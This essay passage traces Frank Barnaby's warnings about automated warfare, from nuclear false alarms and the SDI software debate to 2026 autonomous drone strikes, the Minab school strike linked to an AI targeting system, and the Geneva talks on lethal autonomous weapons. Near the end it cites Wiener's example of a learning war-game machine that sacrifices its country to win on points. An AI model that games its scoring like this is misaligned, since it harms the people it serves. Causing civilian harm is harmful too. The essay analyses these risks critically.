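The missiles with the two short flight times were a limited threat to silos. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough, and the Pershing II, an American missile that arrived in Europe in 1983, could not reach most Soviet silos. But both could hit radars, airfields and headquarters. A leader might therefore have 20 minutes to order a launch before the silos were hit, but could be sure of still being able to give that order only in the first few minutes.

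Barnaby also had reason to doubt the reliability of the equipment that would transmit warnings. Iklé's speech described how American nuclear tests high above the Pacific in 1958 unexpectedly cut off radio communications 600 miles away, in some cases for hours. British scientists later found that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could wipe computer memories and destroy command links beyond the range of the blast. The Americans learned of this only by coincidence. So the first few explosions of a war might disable the equipment leaders needed to find out what was happening.

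### Two false alarms

The American warning system soon produced a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live computers. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected anything, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes.

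On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. This time the numbers changed without any pattern, the displays at different headquarters did not match, and the sensors again showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent chip in a communications device. The device constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to confirm that the line was working, and the chip had begun replacing the zeros with twos. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described both failures in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee that October.

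Barnaby's critics could take some comfort from how these false alarms ended. Computers had twice reported attacks that were not happening, and people caught the errors by checking the reports against sensors that did not depend on those computers. Nobody came close to launching a missile, partly because American plans did not require a launch on a warning alone.

But the check in November took six minutes, which would use up most of the time available if missiles were ten minutes away rather than 30. The check also worked because the sensors were right, whereas in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm largely because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. The alarms therefore support Barnaby's claim that machines would produce false warnings. Whether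 such a warning could start a war depends on whether a country would launch without waiting for proof, and on how tense relations are at the time.

### A defence that computers must run

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", to develop partly space-based defences against ballistic missiles. Four years earlier Barnaby, then at SIPRI, had called space-based missile defence "a dangerous development", because a country able to destroy missiles in space might be tempted to strike first. He thought lasers were the most likely weapon for such a defence.

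By 1986, when he published the book *What on Earth is Star Wars?*, he had added a practical objection about how little time a defence would have. A rising missile is easiest to hit during the three to five minutes when its engines burn, because it gives off a bright flame and still carries all its warheads. Afterwards it may release ten warheads and a cloud of decoys. The Soviet Union had nearly 1,500 land-based strategic missiles in the late 1970s. If it fired them together, and the defence needed one minute of a five-minute burn to detect and track them, the defence would have to destroy about six missiles every second in the remaining four minutes.

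No officer could approve those shots one by one. Computers would have to manage the battle by tracking the targets, assigning weapons to them and checking the results. The computers in Thailand had shared much the same tasks with an assessment officer, but here an officer would not have time to take part. People might not even have time to decide whether the battle should begin.

Many critics of SDI made this point, and David Parnas made the best-known case about the software. Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in June 1985 and published his reasons as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He supported military research in general, but argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the SDI software. Its programmers would not know what decoys and tactics the enemy would use. They could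 not test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear attack, and they could not correct it during a battle that lasted half an hour. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave in between, but one wrong character in a program can change everything it does. Large programs become reliable only after long use, and this one had to work the first time.

The SDI organisation's own computing panel, the Eastport group, replied in December 1985. It agreed that the tightly centralised designs contractors had proposed would need software that nobody could build reliably, but it saw this as a fault of the designs. If battle stations worked mostly on their own and exchanged little information, each would need a simpler program, engineers could test the stations separately, and one failure would not spread to the rest. The system would waste some shots because two stations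 might fire at the same missile, but the panel considered this acceptable.

The disagreement is about whether the parts would be independent. If three layers of defence each miss 20 per cent of what reaches them, and their failures are unrelated, 0.8 per cent of the warheads get through, or about 35 out of 4,400. If all three layers share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about what a decoy looks like, all 4,400 may get through. Parnas answered that the stations would need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and that dividing a program into pieces does not correct its programmers' mistaken beliefs about the enemy. His argument seems stronger, because the panel showed how to keep a fault in one station from spreading but had no way to test the assumptions that all the stations would share.

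Barnaby thought the defence would be frightening even though it was unlikely to work, because an imperfect defence is worth much more to the side that attacks first. Suppose it stopped 95 per cent of incoming warheads. In a full Soviet attack with 4,400 warheads, 220 would still arrive, so the defence would be useless as protection. Barnaby had quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former White House adviser, for whom ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". But if an American first strike had already destroyed nine tenths of the Soviet force, only 22 of the remaining 440 warheads would arrive. Robert Bowman, a retired Air Force officer who campaigned against SDI, went further. According to the American group Vietnam Veterans Against the War (VVAW), he thought the only believable use of the system was "in the hands of an aggressor".

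Twenty-two warheads would still cause a catastrophe, and Soviet submarines would probably have raised the number, so a sane American president would not have been tempted to attack. But Soviet planners could not count on that, or on the software failing. They could respond by building more missiles or by preparing to launch their existing ones sooner.

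## How do his warnings compare with today's autonomous weapons and the debate about them?

Under the timetable Barnaby gave in 1986, war could have become completely automatic between 2006 and 2016. As of 2026, it has not. In Ukraine, both armies fly enormous numbers of drones, but infantry still hold the ground, and most drone operators still steer using the drone's camera, as operators of remotely piloted vehicles did in the 1970s. Machines have taken over particular tasks, though, and in a few cases these now seem to include choosing the target.

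### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The most common automation at the Ukrainian front guides drones in the last moments of an attack. An operator picks a target on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that neither army had used machine vision at scale for anything else by the summer of 2026. The Maverick missile, which Barnaby described after the October 1973 war, already worked in much the same way.

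Ukraine said that the drones that hit Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. That September, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described groups of Ukrainian drones that coordinated with each other and chose when and how to attack. But the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet fielding AI drones at scale. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) similarly reported that drones were striking independently in a few places but had not been widely rolled out.

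On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was controlling the drones when they struck. About six had flown together without transmitting any radio signal, and the wreckage contained cameras but no antennas. It also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. They think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it searched for a target such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports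 that these were the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine had documented.

The missing antennas are good evidence that no person steered the drone at the end, but weaker evidence that it chose a target. A drone using stored pictures and fixed coordinates can also work without a radio, as the cruise missiles of the 1970s did. Only the code could show which kind of drone this was, and the descriptions of the code come from Ukrainian officials and experts. The New York Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, but their article does not show the drone that killed the three people.

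If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, but a narrow one: a person chose the petrol station and the machine chose what to strike there. Barnaby had imagined machines fighting a whole war. He was closer to right about the economics. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia but that resale markets supply it, as one would expect if war is just another use for the microchip.

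Jamming also now gives armies a reason to automate, because a drone that carries its own computer can operate without a radio link. Stares and Tottie did not foresee this in 1974 and expected jamming to hold automation back, because Igloo White depended on its radio links.

### The school in Minab

Barnaby also warned that automated weapons might fail at distinction, the duty under the law of war to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. Software may learn to recognise a propane tank very reliably, but whether the tank is a lawful target depends on who uses the fuel and on whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (the test of proportionality). The Israeli Harpy, an older weapon, has a similar limit. It circles until it detects a radar signal and then checks the signal against a database, but a match does not show whether the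 radar stands on a bunker or on the roof of a hospital. At Zaporizhzhia, however, the worse failure may have been human, since somebody sent the drones to a petrol station in a city.

A much deadlier failure of distinction involved a targeting system that helped people plan strikes. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven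 reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. If an old file listed the building as military, the software could have processed the file correctly and an officer could have approved the result in good faith. Barnaby had feared that a machine would misjudge a person or a lorry it detected. At Minab the mistake may have been made much earlier. A better camera on the missile would then have helped only if something on board could detect the discrepancy and call off the attack. Software might have prevented the strike by flagging how old the information was. Until the Pentagon publishes what happened,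 Minab is poor evidence about whether machines are worse than people at telling civilian from military targets.

It is better evidence of how little "a human makes the final decision" can mean. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, he would have 86 seconds for each. Fifty officers working round the clock would have over an hour for each, and planners may have examined many of the targets months earlier, so the total does not prove that anybody hurried. But however long an officer takes, he is a poor check on the computer if he relies on the same outdated file.

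Campaigners want "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep real control over attacks. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses it, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states on 18 November to act now to preserve such control. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen does not have meaningful control, but the phrase doesn't specify how much he must know or how long he must have. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, extends the idea from military operations to democratic governance in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). On that view, a country could fail the standard in its parliament before a military operation begins.

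### Asaro, Heller and killing without feeling

Barnaby's other objection, that machines kill "without regret", has a legal counterpart in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) by Peter Asaro, an American philosopher. Asaro argues that applying the rules of distinction and proportionality takes judgement about a particular situation, such as whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender. He compares this with a court, where people expect a judge who can see that a rule does not fit the case. If no person has made such a judgement, he argues, the killing is arbitrary and violates the right to life, even if the victim turns out to be a lawful target. He concludes that states and individuals must not let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined in each case that it is legitimate.

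It is hard to say what counts as a case. A gunner who shells a wood makes a judgement about the wood without knowing anything about the individual soldiers in it, and nobody makes a judgement at the moment a soldier steps on a mine. Asaro could accept the shelling, because the gunner has considered this bombardment at this time, and reject the mine. But the operator who sends a drone to a petrol station has also judged something, so the dispute is then about how large an area, and how many hours, one human judgement may cover.

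Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends. Real soldiers are tired and frightened and tend to see what they expect, and psychological research suggests that danger makes this worse. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do. He also denies that they decide anything, since they "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them".

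Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote that remark and call such observations "true but incomplete". Engineers train modern systems on data, so a weapon may pick out a target without following any rule a person wrote. A battlefield that differs slightly from the data can also confuse the weapon. Renic and Schwarz also borrow a reply from the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions have in fact delegated the responsibility for judging those decisions.

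Renic and Schwarz base their larger argument on history. Soldiers have committed many atrocities out of rage, but others were cold and systematic. In the Boer War, British columns under Herbert Kitchener swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag", and cleared out women and children along with the guerrillas. Such a system sorts people into categories and gives them no chance to show that they have been put in the wrong one. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would repeat this systematic violence and would also weaken the moral agency of the people who use them. That is close to what Barnaby seems to have meant by "new barbarism".

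The history shows that an absence of hatred does not guarantee civilians' safety. It does not show that machines would be worse than soldiers under the same orders, since Kitchener's troops were human and their feelings did not save the Boer families. Heller's case is strongest where the orders are lawful and the danger is that a frightened soldier will misread what he sees. It is much weaker where the orders are criminal, because some soldiers will refuse to carry them out, while a machine that follows them perfectly will kill everyone they cover.

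*Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) adds a reason to doubt that the machines will steadily improve. It restates Asaro's concern that automation distances people from moral responsibility, and argues that military systems increasingly define a threat by their previous engagements. If an army trains a system on people it has already attacked and scores it by how well it finds similar people, the score can rise without anyone counting the civilians among them. An army could reduce this risk of careless training by independently checking who was killed.

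### Geneva, 2014 to 2026

In 1974 Barnaby complained that weapons technology would keep advancing while governments negotiated step by step. By that standard, the talks on autonomous weapons started in good time. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a halt to the development of lethal robots. Experts from the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. The Pentagon had already adopted its own directive on them in November 2012. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

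In 2015 scientists signed an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". *War of 2050* (2015), a report on a workshop about the future battlefield, predicted that intelligent machines would be everywhere by mid-century but that humans would still control the use of force. The forecast assumed that combatants would comply with such a ban, though the report acknowledged that there was no way to know what other countries would do. In 2019 states meeting in Geneva agreed on non-binding guiding principles.

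About 100 countries came to favour binding rules, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Before that November's conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Science Diplomat reported that the Americans instead offered a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the diplomats argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. They agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether these would be binding.

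"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, and Barnaby would surely have agreed. But speed only partly explains why there is no treaty, since the diplomats had 12 years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, which was enough time to write one. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and several of the states that develop these weapons did not want to give them up. This fits Barnaby's view that military organisations decide they want weapons before they find reasons for them.

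Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the convention. Governments negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions this way, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the armies that matter most, though it might make the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public.

Any treaty would also be difficult to verify. A drone that attacks only targets an operator has chosen can look identical to one that selects its own, because the difference may be entirely in the software. Investigators learned as much as they did at Zaporizhzhia because the drones had no antennas and the computer was unencrypted, but a government that wanted to cheat could fit an antenna and never use it.

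### Did anyone read him?

Barnaby seems to have preceded this debate without doing much to shape it. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a long bibliography on autonomous weapons from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has no entry for him. It has five entries for Asaro and five for Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that machines could spare civilians because they feel no anger. It also lists a chapter from the 2014 SIPRI Yearbook, in which Barnaby's old institute returned to the subject 40 years after Stares and Tottie. His absence is only weak evidence of neglect, since most of the works listed date from 2012 to 2015 and are available online, but it does suggest that the people in the debate were mainly reading each other.

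Older reading lists don't all include Barnaby's book *The Automated Battlefield*. Ars Electronica's *Bibliography and Further Reading*, apparently compiled for the Austrian arts festival of 1998, includes it. *Bibliography*, a source list for a Stanford student project, omits it but includes several books and articles on military robots from the same decade.

At least one later article, published in about 2009 and dealing with arms control for armed robots, did draw on Barnaby. It cites the same few pages of *The Automated Battlefield* twice, next to a paper on "nonoffensive defense". It proposes to ban certain offensive automatic weapons and make special provisions for defensive ones, which resembles Barnaby's division between forces that can invade and forces that cannot. It also predicts that robots could largely replace human soldiers within one or two decades, much as Barnaby had in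 1986. This arms-control writer apparently valued Barnaby's defence policy. The moral argument reached the campaigners from other people, mainly philosophers and lawyers.

### Wiener and the computer scientists

Renic and Schwarz go back to Norbert Wiener for a forerunner. Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1950 he warned about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". His 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* added the more technical warning that a machine that learns can act faster than its makers can follow, so they may find out too late that they gave it the wrong goal. His example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring does not match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to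 win on points. Nothing in the accounts of Barnaby's book suggests that he also saw that a machine could follow its instructions exactly and still cause a disaster.

*Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman, came out a year after Barnaby's book. Many of its contributors were computer scientists who knew from experience that large programs fail, often in situations the programmers had not imagined. Like David Parnas, who wrote about missile defence, they doubted that anyone could test military software properly before a war. Barnaby, who had worked on bombs, seems to have trusted the equipment more than they did, since his plan for defending Europe relied on missiles performing well.

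Wiener urged scientists to think harder about their purposes, and the computer scientists gave governments reasons to distrust the programs. Barnaby added the idea of non-provocative defence. The negotiators in Geneva have a much narrower task, because even a binding ban on autonomous weapons would still let a government build an army for invasion, as long as people chose the targets.
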